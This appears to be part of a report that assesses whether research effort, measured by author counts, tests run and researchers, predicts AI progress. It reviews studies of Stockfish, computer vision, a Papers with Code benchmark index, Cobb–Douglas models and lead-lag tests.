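Benchmark scores offer a partial check on whether the team score measures more than fame, because an inventor's fame does not make a model more accurate. If the team score measured only fame, it should not predict gains once compute is held constant. Fame unrelated to benchmark results adds noise to the team score, which would normally pull the elasticity towards zero. Judging by this noise alone, the true effect of skill may be larger than the estimate.

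Money is harder to rule out because the team score includes the grants and rank of the authors' institutions, so it partly measures resources. The compute figure covers only the final training run, not the trial runs in which researchers test different settings. Besiroglu and colleagues treat this omission as noise that lowers the estimated elasticity for compute. But if well-funded teams run more trials, the estimated effect of team quality will include some of the effect of that unmeasured compute.

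Papers from teams with more computing power tend to receive more citations. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) examines papers from leading language-processing conferences, controlling for year, venue, topic, team size and number of organisations. A tenfold increase in reported GPU capability is associated with 18.8% more citations, after adding one to each paper's count, and with 61.2% more in a model of the raw counts. For a doubling of GPU capability, the increase is a modest 5% or so by the first estimate and about 15% by the second. Well-equipped teams probably receive somewhat higher quality scores than their skill alone would earn.

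A direct test would require recording all the compute each project used, including failed runs, and measuring how much the elasticity for team quality fell after accounting for it. Few academic papers include such records.

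## Author counts and software efficiency in chess, vision and other fields

Before relying on a measure of effort, a forecaster should check that the data rule out λ = 0. The measure passes this test if the idea production function fits clearly better with λ estimated from the data than with λ fixed at zero, which leaves effort out. Erdil and colleagues ran the test on the American economy and on a chess engine. They also estimated λ in four other fields, including computer vision, but had too little data in those fields to run the test.

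### Sixty-seven years that count as three

For the American economy, Erdil and colleagues reused Bloom's team's data for 1948 to 2014. They measured output as total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital do not account for, and effort as research spending divided by a graduate's wage. Ordinary regression on logarithms fails here because American productivity fell between 1976 and 1983. They therefore used a model that adds a random amount, which can be negative, to the growth the equation predicts, and looked for the parameters that make the actual history most probable.

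Their best estimate of λ is 1.33, with a standard error of 0.82. The range within two standard errors, about −0.3 to 3.0, includes both zero and the value of 1 that Bloom's team assumed. The p-value of 0.13 means that if effort had no influence, chance alone would improve the fit at least this much about 13% of the time. When they refitted the model to 100 resampled versions of the data, λ was negative in six.

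Sixty-seven years of data ought to be enough for an equation with so few parameters. The trouble is that productivity and effort rose almost in parallel, and their logarithms have a correlation of 0.974. To see what this does, rescale the logarithm of productivity (x) and the logarithm of effort (z) so that each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and call their correlation ρ. The best guess of z from x is then ρx, and the part of effort that productivity does not already account for is

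u = z − ρx

The variance of u is 1 − 2ρ² + ρ², which is 1 − ρ². The other part of effort, ρx, moves exactly in step with productivity, so a regression has no way to decide whether growth changed because of effort or because ideas got harder to find. Only u carries information about λ. The squared standard error of a regression slope is the variance of the noise (s²) divided by the number of observations (n) times the variance of the explanatory variable, which here gives

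(standard error of λ)² = s² / (n × (1 − ρ²))

A sample of n correlated observations gives as much precision as n × (1 − ρ²) uncorrelated ones. With ρ at 0.974, 1 − ρ² is 0.051, so 67 years of data are equivalent to about three uncorrelated years. The standard errors are 4.4 times as large as they would be without the correlation. Matching the precision of 67 uncorrelated years would take about 1,300 years of data like these.

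The correlation is much less of a problem for estimating r. Most combinations of λ and β fit the data poorly, and the rest fit about equally well. In those that fit, a high λ goes with a high β. Among the resamples with a positive λ, the median r is 0.25, with a standard error of 0.056. So r can be estimated precisely even from data that don't establish whether effort matters at all.

Erdil and colleagues conclude that anyone who believes growth in research drove American productivity must have other reasons to believe it. That is fair, but the result is equally poor evidence that λ is zero, since a test with three effective observations would usually miss a large effect. They say a similar criticism applies to the other cases in Bloom's study, though they did not test those. It very likely applies to chips, because transistor counts and research effort both grew at nearly constant rates,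 which makes λ and β hardest to separate.

### Whose effort counts

The weak result for productivity strengthens an older complaint that Bloom's team chose poor measures of effort. Guzey and colleagues made this case most fully for Moore's law. They started from the finding that sustaining Moore's law takes 18 times as many researchers as in 1971, and eliminated that increase in four steps.

| Adjustment | Remaining rise in researchers | Basis |
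|---|---|---|
| None | 18-fold | Bloom's main estimate |
| Leave out research unrelated to semiconductors | 8-fold | An alternative count by Bloom's team |
| Leave out half of the rest, as unrelated to transistor density | 4-fold | Assumption |
| Count the average researcher as a quarter as productive as in 1971 | None | Assumption, based on studies of gifted young people |
| Halve output again because the firms are older and slower | Falls by half | Assumption |

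They call this a hypothetical exercise and say it is extremely unlikely that the number of researchers needed really stayed constant. They wanted to show how much depends on choices that the data do not settle. The second adjustment has some support, since Qualcomm, Broadcom and Nvidia, which design chips but outsource manufacturing, account for about 102,000 of the researchers that Bloom's team counted for 2014. The last adjustment does not belong, because a firm whose researchers achieve less as it ages has had a real fall in research productivity, whatever the cause.

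The talent adjustment matters most for author counts. Bloom's team used wages to adjust for less able recruits, but Guzey and colleagues reply that pay varies far less than ability. Steve Wozniak, who went on to design Apple's first computers, earned $25,000 at Hewlett-Packard in 1976, about 1.2 times the average for male graduates. Suppose a field loses ten exceptional researchers and replaces them with 1,000 ordinary ones at a fifth of the pay. Spending on salaries and measured effort both rise 20-fold, even if the newcomers achieve no more than the ten did. In a field that is gaining talent, the same error would understate the growth in effort.

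In a note that Guzey and colleagues printed with their essay, Bloom's team asked whether anyone really believes that the worldwide number of researchers working on Moore's law, adjusted for quality, was the same in 2005 as in 1975. The blog Nintil also defends the result, arguing that it holds for any measure of research spending. Both replies make a convincing case that effort rose while growth did not. But they offer no evidence that λ is above zero, and falling productivity cannot show that it is.

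Measurement error may explain why the test failed. Errors in the effort series bias the estimate of λ towards zero, and noise in the output series widens its margin of error. Total factor productivity is a noisy measure of technology. Guzey and colleagues point out that it fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000.

Timing is another weakness. Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, object that Bloom's team compared each year's growth with the same year's research, although research adds to a stock of knowledge that yields benefits over many years. This hardly matters if effort grows at a constant rate, because effort five years ago is then a fixed fraction of effort today, and the delay changes only the constant θ. But any information about λ comes from the years when effort departed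 from its trend, and matching those to the wrong years of output could hide a real effect.

### Stockfish

Stockfish, a free chess engine that volunteers improve, has much better data. Its developers change it often and measure the playing strength of successive versions in Elo points, a rating scale on which a lead of 100 points means an expected score of about 64%. Erdil and colleagues turned these ratings into software efficiency by asking how much faster an old version would have to run to play as well as a new one:

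efficiency gain = exp(rating gain / 143)

A gain of 100 points gives a factor of 2.01, so it counts as a doubling. The data include 255 measurements of efficiency over about a decade.

They measured effort by the number of tests that developers complete each day on Fishtest, a network of computers that plays thousands of games to check whether a proposed change helps. This number counts experiments rather than people. It rises when developers have more ideas to try or when supporters lend more computers, so the result does not apply directly to author counts.

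Tests per day rose and fell much more irregularly than efficiency did, and that made it possible to estimate λ and β separately.

| Parameter | Estimate | Standard error | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ | 0.392 | 0.079 | Twice the tests make progress about 31% faster |
| β | 0.476 | 0.066 | Each doubling of efficiency slows progress by about 28% |
| r | 0.825 | 0.15 | Below 1, but not significantly |

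A statistical test rejects λ = 0 with a p-value of 0.004. Erdil and colleagues also fitted the equation with and without effort to the first 80% of the data and tested both versions on the rest. The version with effort made the held-out measurements about 16 times as probable, which averages to less than 6% for each of the roughly 51 measurements. They placed the split so that the fitted part included 2020, when a small neural network for judging positions produced a sudden jump in strength. If the jump had fallen in the held-out part, the comparison would mainly have shown which version better predicted that one event.

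This modest advantage would be even smaller for a forecaster, because the equation used the actual number of tests during the held-out period. Someone predicting Stockfish's progress in advance would have to predict that number too.

Progress may also lead to more testing. If a promising new method leads developers to run more tests, the two will rise together even if the extra tests add little. Economists usually deal with this by finding an instrument, something that affects progress only by changing effort, such as a fault that takes half the testing computers offline for a month. Erdil and colleagues looked for one and found nothing suitable. They warn that the bias could go in either direction and that extra controls might overturn the finding.

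Stockfish also shows that dividing one growth rate by the other can give a misleading r. Its efficiency grew by 55% a year and its tests by 23%, which gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value of 0.825. The division is valid only in steady growth, and according to the fitted equation Stockfish was far from it. With tests growing at 23% a year, efficiency growth should eventually settle at 0.825 × 23%, or 19% a year. It was faster than that because developers were still finding easier improvements.

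### From rating points to speed

The fitted r depends on the conversion from Elo points, which is less certain than the small standard errors suggest. The conversion's constant of 143 matches a rule in *Useful data*, a page of measurements in the Stockfish project's wiki, that a 1% increase in speed is worth 1.43 Elo points in longer games. The page recommends the rule only for speedups below about 5%, but Erdil and colleagues applied it to gains many times that size.

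The same wiki page can be used to check the formula, since it compares Stockfish 14 (2021) with Stockfish 17 (2024) under unequal time limits. In longer games, Stockfish 14 needs about 16 times as much thinking time to match Stockfish 17. The table compares this figure with the formula's result, using two sets of starting positions from the wiki and the Computer Chess Index (2026) ratings for long games.

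| Source of the rating gap | Gap in points | Speedup according to the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Wiki, openings that favour one side | 164 | 3.1 |
| Wiki, more balanced openings | 72 | 1.6 |
| Computer Chess Index | 61 | 1.5 |

The formula gives far less than 16 in every row. The 16 is partly extrapolated, but Stockfish 14 still trailed by 46 points in the first set of openings with eight times the thinking time. Rating gaps also depend on how often games are drawn, because draws hide differences in strength. With the balanced openings, 62% of game pairs ended level, compared with 15% with the others.

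The logarithm of 16 is 2.4 times the logarithm of 3.1. If the formula understated every gain in Stockfish's history in that proportion, r would also be 2.4 times as large, or about 2.0. The error was probably smaller for older versions. In very fast games, 20% more time added 38 rating points to Stockfish 7 but only 25 to Stockfish 15, so a rating point now represents a larger gain in speed. A constant conversion would therefore exaggerate the slowdown in progress, which raises the estimated β and lowers the estimated r. Epoch AI gives the chess estimate more weight than its estimates for other software because the chess data are best, and treats it as weak evidence against an acceleration driven by software alone. These doubts weaken the claim that r is below 1 more than they weaken the evidence that tests matter.

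### Measuring efficiency in computer vision

Nobody in machine learning keeps a record like Stockfish's, so researchers have to infer efficiency from published results. Efficiency differs from a benchmark score. If a new model scores 75% on ImageNet with half the computation an older one needed for that score, efficiency has doubled but the state of the art has not changed. Training the old design on ten times as many chips raises the score without changing efficiency.

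A score therefore mixes the work of researchers with the size of the budget. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, separated the two using 124 ImageNet models. Their equation is

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

where C stands for effective computing, D for effective data, and σ is a curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model needs both, since a low value of either one drags down the product. C increases with the logarithm of the computing used in training and also with the year of publication. The effect of the year is their measure of better algorithms, because it captures how much more accurate a later model is with the same computing and data. D has the same form.

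In the fitted equation, each year adds 0.159 to C, and multiplying computing by e (about 2.7) adds 0.154. A year of better algorithms therefore raises C slightly more than multiplying computing by e does, which is equivalent to doubling computing about every eight months. Averaging over resampled data gives a doubling time of nine months, with a 95% range of 4 to 25 months.

They then divided the gains between well-known models into parts. Each factor's share depends on the order in which one swaps in the newer model's date, computing and data, so they averaged over all six orders. Between AlexNet, the 2012 network that made deep learning popular, and the later ResNet-50, algorithms account for 65% of the fall in errors and computing for the rest. From ResNet-50 to BiT-L, a much larger model, algorithms account for only 31%. *Revisiting algorithmic progress* (2022), a shorter account, puts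 the overall split at roughly 45% algorithms, 45% computing and 10% data. By that estimate, an analyst who compares author counts with scores is using gains that came more from computing and data than from algorithms.

The more direct way to measure efficiency is to fix a score and record how much less computing each new model needs to reach it. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown did this earlier for AlexNet's score and found that the requirement halved every 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu criticise the method because its result depends on the score chosen. They estimate a halving time of 7.7 months for an accuracy of 60% and 0.7 months for 88%, which would change the estimate of r about elevenfold. Old designs might need almost unlimited computing to reach a recent record, so with a hard target the method attributes nearly all the progress to algorithms.

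Erdil and Besiroglu's own method avoids this choice, but it assumes that algorithms improved at the same rate every year. They made this assumption because they had too few models to estimate each year separately, and they warn against concluding that the pace really was constant. The method therefore yields a single growth rate for the whole decade, so it can't be used to test λ, which requires checking whether progress sped up in the years when more authors arrived.

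Some new designs also beat old ones only when they have plenty of computing power. Part of the measured efficiency gain may therefore be adaptation to bigger machines, and that part would have been of little use to researchers in 2012.

### One growth rate for each field

Erdil and colleagues nevertheless used the vision figure, along with similar ones for reinforcement learning, SAT solvers and linear programming. In reinforcement learning, efficiency means needing less practice to reach a given score. SAT solvers search for a combination of true and false values that satisfies a logical formula. Linear programming finds the best way to meet a set of constraints, such as the cheapest delivery schedule. To measure effort, the team counted unique authors on papers that OpenAlex files under certain topic labels.

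Since one growth rate cannot determine two parameters, they had to add prior assumptions. Their prior for both λ and β had a median of 1, with 90% of the probability between 0.08 and 12.7. The table gives the resulting medians, with 90% ranges in brackets, and the ratio of the two growth rates in the last column.

| Field | Period | Efficiency doubles every | λ | r | Ratio of growth rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
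| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.41 (0.29–6.02) | 1.44 (0.82–2.42) | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.48 (0.27–6.65) | 1.58 (0.46–3.67) | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 2.14 (0.39–11.31) | 3.54 (1.28–6.90) | 4.17 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.26 (0.22–5.77) | 1.08 (0.25–3.10) | 1.51 |

None of these values of λ is evidence that authors matter. The starting range allows only positive values, so the method would return a positive λ even for a field where effort had no influence. The data constrain λ only weakly, so its ranges remain very wide. The ranges for r are narrower, but the medians for vision and reinforcement learning are close to the ratio of growth rates, a shortcut that was wrong by a factor of three for Stockfish. Erdil and colleagues call the results tentative and note that a model cannot be checked against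 a single observation.

The efficiency figures are also less certain than they look in the table. The two-year doubling time for SAT solvers combines the usual doubling time for hardware with a claim in one study's abstract that better algorithms mattered at least as much as better hardware. For linear programming, the underlying study found a ninefold gain from algorithms over 20 years, but about a 50-fold gain on problems where some quantities must be whole numbers. With the same author counts, the larger gain would raise the ratio in the last column from 1.5 to 2.7. The vision figure ranges from 4 to 25 months, which alone would put the ratio anywhere from about 3.3 to 0.5.

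### The choice of labels

For vision, Erdil and colleagues counted only authors of papers that carry two OpenAlex labels at once, "computer vision" and "deep learning". The other fields have one label each. Working backwards from the table gives the growth in authors that these labels imply:

| Field | Growth rate of efficiency | Growth rate of authors | Rise in authors over the period |
|---|---|---|---|
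| Computer vision | 0.92 a year | 0.64 a year | About 600-fold |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.76 a year | 0.46 a year | About 6-fold |
| SAT solvers | 0.35 a year | 0.08 a year | About 6-fold |
| Linear programming | 0.11 a year | 0.07 a year | About 4-fold |

(The growth rates are continuous, so 0.69 a year means doubling every year.) The number of people working on computer vision could not plausibly have risen 600-fold in ten years. Few papers in 2012 were about deep learning, and many of the later authors must have been vision researchers who switched to it from older methods. Under the narrow label, they count as new authors.

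A broader label would change the result a lot. Besiroglu's thesis found a roughly tenfold rise in vision researchers, though over a different period. If the number of authors had risen tenfold between 2012 and 2022, the ratio of growth rates would be 4.0 instead of 1.45, and with a hundredfold rise it would be 2.0. The narrow label is also reasonable, because people who never worked on deep learning probably contributed little to its efficiency.

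Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that their results are sensitive to the measure of effort, but they do not report how r changes under other labels. They say they had no principled way to choose a measure, because comparing measures by fit would require more than one growth rate per field.

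## An index of thousands of benchmarks set against researchers and computing power

Erdil and colleagues had a single growth rate for most of their fields. Douglas and Verstyuk instead combined all of AI into a few long series, some spanning five decades. They asked whether computing power and the number of researchers together explain the growth of AI papers, patents and benchmark results, so papers are an output in their study.

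### One number from 8,858 leaderboards

Single benchmarks saturate, so Douglas and Verstyuk combined many of them into an index that can stay useful after any one does. They downloaded the Papers with Code database in November 2024, eight months before it closed. Each benchmark in their data is a pair of a task and a dataset, such as English–German translation on a 2016 test set. The database held 8,858 valid pairs, but only 1,106 had ten or more results.

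They measure each new record by its proportional improvement on the old one. On any given day the index grows by

average improvement × (pairs that improved that day) / (pairs added in the past year)

The average gives each pair a weight equal to the number of results reported on it so far, so popular benchmarks count for more. If a pair with 30 past results improves by 2% on the same day that a pair with 10 past results improves by 10%, the weighted average is 4%. If people added 100 pairs in the past year, the index then rises by 4% × 2/100, or 0.08%. Douglas and Verstyuk also built versions that divide by all the pairs ever added, but they prefer to count only pairs from the past year because obsolete tests then stop affecting the result. Their series starts in 2009, when the database reached 50 pairs.

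Proportional improvement is a poor measure of progress on test scores. A rise in accuracy from 90% to 95% counts as a 5.6% improvement, but as 50% if the leaderboard reports the error rate. Video games distort the index further because their scores aren't capped at 100%, so a program that goes from 1,000 points to 10,000 has improved by 900%. Douglas and Verstyuk label ten jumps in their plot of the index, and three have an Atari game as the example.

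### What new benchmarks do to the index

Douglas and Verstyuk intend the index to grow both when models improve on old benchmarks and when people introduce new ones. New tests raise it because early models usually do badly on them, and a rise in score from 10% to 20% counts as a 100% improvement. Harder tests can therefore speed up the index's growth even if the models improve no faster than before. Because writing tests is research work, a field with more researchers will probably produce more benchmarks, which links the index to the number of researchers for reasons unrelated to better models.

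Dividing by newly added pairs has a less obvious effect. Suppose people add 100 tests a year, and models improve on each test by 10% once a year for five years. That makes 500 records a year, and the index grows at a rate of 500 × 10% / 100, or 0.5 a year. The table shows what happens one year after people change the number of tests they add.

| New tests a year | Records a year | Growth rate of the index |
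|---|---|---|
| 50 | 450 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 500 | 0.5 |
| 200 | 600 | 0.3 |

A burst of new tests temporarily slows the index, and a drop in new tests speeds it up, even though fewer records are being broken. In every row the rate returns to 0.5 within five years. Ott and colleagues, who studied the same database, found that the creation of language benchmarks accelerated strongly in 2015–2018 and slowed in 2020. For language, the formula would therefore have slowed the index at first and sped it up afterwards. It is unclear whether the same happened across all of AI. The database held 2,298 benchmark datasets in June 2020, according to *A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence* (2020). Datasets are a different unit from task–dataset pairs, so the comparison shows only that people kept adding tests.

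Epoch AI has built an index that avoids this problem. Its statistical model gives each AI model a single capability score and each benchmark a single difficulty score, much as a chess site rates both players and puzzles, and estimates how quickly each benchmark saturates. The version Epoch describes covers about 40 benchmarks and 200 models. Adding a benchmark gives more information about the models tested on it but doesn't by itself raise the index.

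### The equation and its exponent

To explain their output series, Douglas and Verstyuk use the Cobb–Douglas production function, which economists have used since 1928:

Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

Y is the output, such as the number of AI papers published in a year or the level of the index. K is the stock of computing power in the United States. Douglas and Verstyuk divided business investment in computers by the price of computing power, added up the results over the years and subtracted depreciation. Almost all the growth in K comes from the falling price. L is the number of Americans employed as computer systems analysts and computer scientists. A covers everything else and sets the scale.

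The exponents are elasticities, so when α is 0.2, doubling computing power raises output by 15% and doubling the number of people raises it by 74%. Doubling both inputs doubles output because the exponents add up to 1.

Douglas and Verstyuk took α from payrolls instead of fitting it to their output data. A firm that maximises profit hires until one more researcher adds as much revenue as that researcher costs. If the price of a unit of output is p and the wage is w, this means

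w = (1−α) · pY / L

and multiplying both sides by L/(pY) gives

wL / (pY) = 1−α

The exponent on people therefore equals the share of a firm's revenue, after paying suppliers, that goes to staff. In the American scientific research and development services industry, that share was about 80% in 2017, so α is about 0.20. For the whole American economy, α is about 0.45.

Regressing output on both inputs would have been more direct, but the estimates would be biased because managers hire people and buy computers when research is going well. Douglas and Verstyuk also had too few observations to estimate much. They sensibly avoided both problems by taking α from other data, but this means they never used their output series to test whether 0.8 is the right exponent for researchers.

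### Thirty-two times the computing, twice the papers

Computing power that doubles every two years rises 32-fold in a decade. In this model, research output scales with computing power with an exponent of 0.2, so a 32-fold rise doubles it. Having 2.4 times as many people would also double it. The study's main result is that AI papers and patents did double about every ten years.

The calculation keeps the number of people fixed, but the model that Douglas and Verstyuk plotted lets it vary. If that number grew by 5% a year, L^0.8 would rise by a factor of about 1.5 over a decade, and output would nearly triple. This may be why papers and patents mostly lie above the model's line in the early decades and below it in the last decade.

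The equation also describes benchmark records poorly, because a record can't fall the way the yearly number of papers can. If American firms scrapped computers faster than they replaced them and also cut staff, the equation would predict a fall in the state of the art. Douglas and Verstyuk concede in a footnote that they would then have to conclude that productivity had risen. The problem isn't visible while everything grows steadily, because a yearly flow and the stock it builds up then grow at the same rate.

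### Reading the fits

Douglas and Verstyuk estimated only the height of the line for each output, because the payroll figure and the two inputs had already determined its slope. The table gives R², the share of the variation in an output's logarithm that the model accounts for.

| Output | Observations | R² |
|---|---|---|
| AI patents a year | 25 | 0.93 |
| AI papers a year | 26 | 0.88 |
| Chess engine ratings | 22 | 0.79 |
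| Benchmark index | 14 | 0.73 |
| Language modelling (Penn Treebank) | 9 | 0.71 |
| Image classification (ImageNet) | 12 | 0.66 |

The benchmark index and the chess ratings doubled about every 2.5 to 3 years, which is a 10- to 16-fold rise in a decade. Computing power alone accounts for a doubling. An R² of 0.73 sounds much better than that because a model can earn it just by rising in the right direction. If an output grows steadily at rate g and the model at rate m, and the analyst fits only the height of the line, then

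R² = 1 − (1 − m/g)²

A model that predicts half of the index's growth has an R² of 0.75, so an R² of 0.73 is what one would expect from a model that predicts about 48% of the growth. For papers, where the model seems to grow too fast, an R² of 0.88 corresponds to an overshoot of about 35%. Random scatter also lowers R², so the real errors in slope may be smaller.

Douglas and Verstyuk show that their model fits much better than one in which output doubles every two years along with computing power, but that is an easy comparison. A plain exponential trend fitted to each series would be harder to beat. It would fit very well, because they report that most of their measures grew at roughly constant rates over long periods. No published reply or revised version seems to have appeared since January 2025, so probably nobody has tested their model against such a trend.

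The small number of observations also weakens their remark that the "AI winters", periods of reduced funding such as 1974–1980, do not look like outliers. They have one observation per decade before 2000, so a slump that began and ended between two observations would barely show in the data.

### The AI share of computers and of people

Most American computers have nothing to do with AI research. That doesn't matter if AI's share of computing is constant, because A absorbs any fixed fraction. Douglas and Verstyuk assume a constant share but give good reasons to doubt it. They calculate that the revenue of Nvidia, whose chips train most AI models, was equal to 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 and 18% in 2022.

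With an exponent of 0.2, a sixfold rise in share contributes only a factor of 1.43. Ordinary growth in computing from 2010 to 2022 contributes another factor of 2.3, for a combined factor of 3.3. If the index doubled every 2.5 to 3 years, it rose between 16- and 28-fold over that time. To fill the gap, the number of people would have had to grow at least sevenfold, but in the study's own data the growth of this occupation slowed substantially after 2000.

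Douglas and Verstyuk also cite evidence that the computing used to train individual milestone models grew much faster, doubling every six months between 2010 and 2022. At that pace computing power rises about a million-fold in a decade, and the model predicts a 16-fold rise in output. That would match the index well but, as Douglas and Verstyuk acknowledge, it would make the prediction for papers far too high. Growth in single training runs also overstates growth in total computing power, because a lab can train a much larger model by giving it a bigger share of the computers it already has.

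More recent figures support this. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. With α at 0.2, that growth alone would double output about every three years. The share is plainly not constant at present, though Douglas and Verstyuk point out that it can't keep rising for ever because it can't exceed 100%.

The same objection is more serious for the workforce measure, L, which includes systems analysts who maintain payroll software as well as scientists who design new models. If AI's share of this workforce rose fivefold, output in the model would rise 3.6-fold, compared with 1.4-fold for the same rise in AI's share of computing. Douglas and Verstyuk examine the computing share at length but assume that the number of AI researchers moves in proportion to the whole occupation. A forecaster interested in research effort would most want to check this assumption,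 and author counts from paper databases would be one way to do it.

Both inputs also cover only the United States, while the papers, patents and benchmark results come from all over the world. If AI research grew faster abroad than in the United States, the model would understate the growth of the inputs.

### Payrolls elsewhere

An α of 0.20 describes research firms in general, which spend most of their money on staff, and the figure is very different in other industries. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) also models the AI sector with a Cobb–Douglas function, but uses information and communication technology as a stand-in, with a labour share of 0.66 and so an α of 0.34. Epoch AI has published the 2025 spending of two Chinese AI developers that had to disclose their accounts when they went public. MiniMax spent $142 million on computing for research and $48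 million on staff in nine months, and Z.ai spent $183 million and $72 million in six. The table applies each α to a 32-fold rise in computing power, with the number of people held fixed.

| Basis for α | α | Rise in output over a decade | Output doubles every |
|---|---|---|---|
| American research services, 2017 | 0.20 | 2-fold | 10 years |
| Information and communication technology | 0.34 | 3.2-fold | 5.9 years |
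| Whole American economy | 0.45 | 4.8-fold | 4.4 years |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 0.72 | 12-fold | 2.8 years |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | 0.75 | 13-fold | 2.7 years |

For the two companies, α is the cost of research computing divided by the combined cost of research computing and staff. Their staff costs include people who do no research, so the true α for their research may be even higher. With α measured this way, the model matches the 2.5 to 3 years that benchmark results took to double, but it fits the growth of papers badly. The agreement between 32^0.2 and the growth of papers therefore depends heavily on the choice of industry.

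The study's conclusion about researchers depends on the same choice. Douglas and Verstyuk write that extra researchers "translate almost fully into research output", because the exponent on labour is 0.8. With the companies' figures the exponent is between 0.25 and 0.28, so doubling the number of researchers raises output by about 20% instead of 74%.

The right α for AI research over the whole period is hard to determine. A Cobb–Douglas function implies that the shares of spending never change, but in AI they almost certainly have. An earlier Epoch AI study found that hardware made up 47–67% of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic's half-yearly computing bill rose from $2.33 billion to $8.95 billion between 2025 and 2026. Payroll shares also match the exponent only if firms have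 settled on the most profitable mix of people and machines, and companies that are racing to expand and losing money on research may be far from it. Cunningham and colleagues, who use a similar cost-share argument for AI systems that do research, say there is almost no data on how much the labs spend running them.

Douglas and Verstyuk find support for a low α in scaling laws, which describe how one type of model improves when trained with more computing power. The exponents in these laws are mostly between 0.05 and 0.15. But α and these exponents describe different things, as they explain, because a scaling law holds the design of the model fixed while a research field keeps changing it. They also cite a study of reinforcement learning with an exponent of 0.6. With such a wide range, it is not very surprising that some scaling laws come close to 0.2.

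### Papers as an output

Bloom's team used the number of papers on cancer to measure research effort, and some forecasters do the same with papers on language models. In their equation, Douglas and Verstyuk treat both papers and benchmark results as outputs of people and computers. If they are right, dividing benchmark gains by the number of papers compares two outputs of the same work and does not measure research productivity.

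Paper counts could still help a forecaster even if an extra paper does nothing for the state of the art. If the same researchers and computers produce both papers and better scores, the two will rise together. In these data both rose, but papers doubled in a decade while the index rose at least tenfold.

The slow growth of papers partly reflects the choice of database. Douglas and Verstyuk counted papers in the "artificial intelligence" category of Web of Science. The arXiv-based count that Karl and colleagues cite doubles every 23 months, which means it grows about 37-fold in a decade. If Douglas and Verstyuk had used that series, 32^0.2 would not have come close to the growth of papers, and papers would have outpaced the benchmarks.

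The equation also compares each year's output with the researchers and computing power of the same year, a practice that Alston and Pardey criticised in Bloom's study. Because the series are so smooth, the equation would fit about as well if the researchers had arrived after the gains.

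## Whether researchers arrive before or after a breakthrough

Author counts can help forecast a breakthrough only if researchers enter a field before its benchmark scores jump. If they arrive afterwards, a rising count just confirms a breakthrough already visible on the leaderboard.

### Testing for a lead

The usual test goes back to the economist Clive Granger in 1969. An analyst first predicts each year's gain from the previous year's gain alone, then adds the previous year's effort:

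gain this year = a + b · (gain last year)

gain this year = a + b · (gain last year) + c · (effort last year)

If the second equation predicts clearly better, effort precedes gains. The analyst then swaps the two series and checks whether last year's gain improves a prediction of this year's effort. *The relationship between the number of editorial board members and the scientific output of universities in the chemistry field* (2017) applies this method to universities' editorial board seats and article counts.

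The equation has to include each series' own past values because gains often come in runs. If authors join in years with large gains, last year's growth in authors would seem to predict this year's gain, even if it only reflected last year's gain.

Adding any variable improves the fit to past data a little, so the analyst needs to know whether the improvement is more than luck. The usual measure is

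F = ((S₁ − S₂) / m) / (S₂ / (n − 2m − 1))

where S₁ and S₂ are the sums of squared errors without and with the other series, m is the number of past years that each series contributes, and n is the number of years in the regression. Ten years of data with m = 1 give nine usable years, because the first year has no predecessor. F then has to exceed about 6 to be significant at the usual 5% level, which means that adding effort must halve the squared error. Newcomers may need more than a year to switch fields, but if the analyst allows for two past years, the added series must remove about 86% of the squared error. With so little data, the test would miss all but very large effects.

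A series can also pass the test without causing anything, as a barometer falls before a storm. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*, a 2025 study, applies the test to the shares of AI papers from China, the United States, the European Union and India, and cautions that the results show which series moves first but not whether one causes another.

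### An invented field where papers follow

In this field the state of the art jumps in years 3 and 7, and the number of papers surges one year after each jump. The papers do not affect the scores.

| Year | State of the art | Log-odds gain | Papers | Growth in papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 0.1 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 2 | 55% | 0.1 | 1,100 | 10% |
| 3 | 69% | 0.6 | 1,210 | 10% |
| 4 | 71% | 0.1 | 1,936 | 60% |
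| 5 | 73% | 0.1 | 2,130 | 10% |
| 6 | 75% | 0.1 | 2,343 | 10% |
| 7 | 85% | 0.6 | 2,577 | 10% |
| 8 | 86% | 0.1 | 4,123 | 60% |
| 9 | 87% | 0.1 | 4,535 | 10% |
| 10 | 88% | 0.1 | 4,989 | 10% |

Every jump in scores brings a surge of papers a year later. The number of papers and the log-odds of the score have a correlation of 0.92, but this doesn't mean that more papers bring better scores. Comparing each year's gain with the same year's growth in papers misses the one-year delay and gives a correlation of −0.25, even though the two are related.

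The lead-lag test gets the order right. The table shows the typical error of each prediction (the square root of the average squared error).

| Series to predict | Error using its own past | Error after adding last year's value of the other series |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds gain | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Growth in papers | 20 points | 0 |

The previous year's benchmark gains perfectly predict growth in papers, but the previous year's growth in papers barely improves predictions of benchmark gains (F = 1.1, below the required 6).

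Inconsistent dating can reverse this result. If an analyst dates papers by their preprints but takes scores from journal versions published two years later, the jumps appear in years 5 and 9, after the surges of years 4 and 8. Papers then seem to lead scores by a year. Yearly data can also hide the order, because a score jump in January and a surge of papers in November fall in the same year.

### The communities behind 25 benchmarks

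Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues (2021), in *Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks*, studied who is present when a score improves. They matched about 2,000 results on 25 popular benchmarks from Papers with Code to the papers that reported them. They then looked for communities by linking researchers and institutions through more than co-authorship, to see how entrants, from universities to large technology companies, react to their own and others' achievements.

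Research communities were more likely to improve the state of the art if they combined universities and companies, spanned several institutions and persevered. According to Ott and colleagues' summary of the study, long-term partnerships made most of the jumps in performance, and most of these partnerships joined American or Asian universities with companies such as Google or Facebook.

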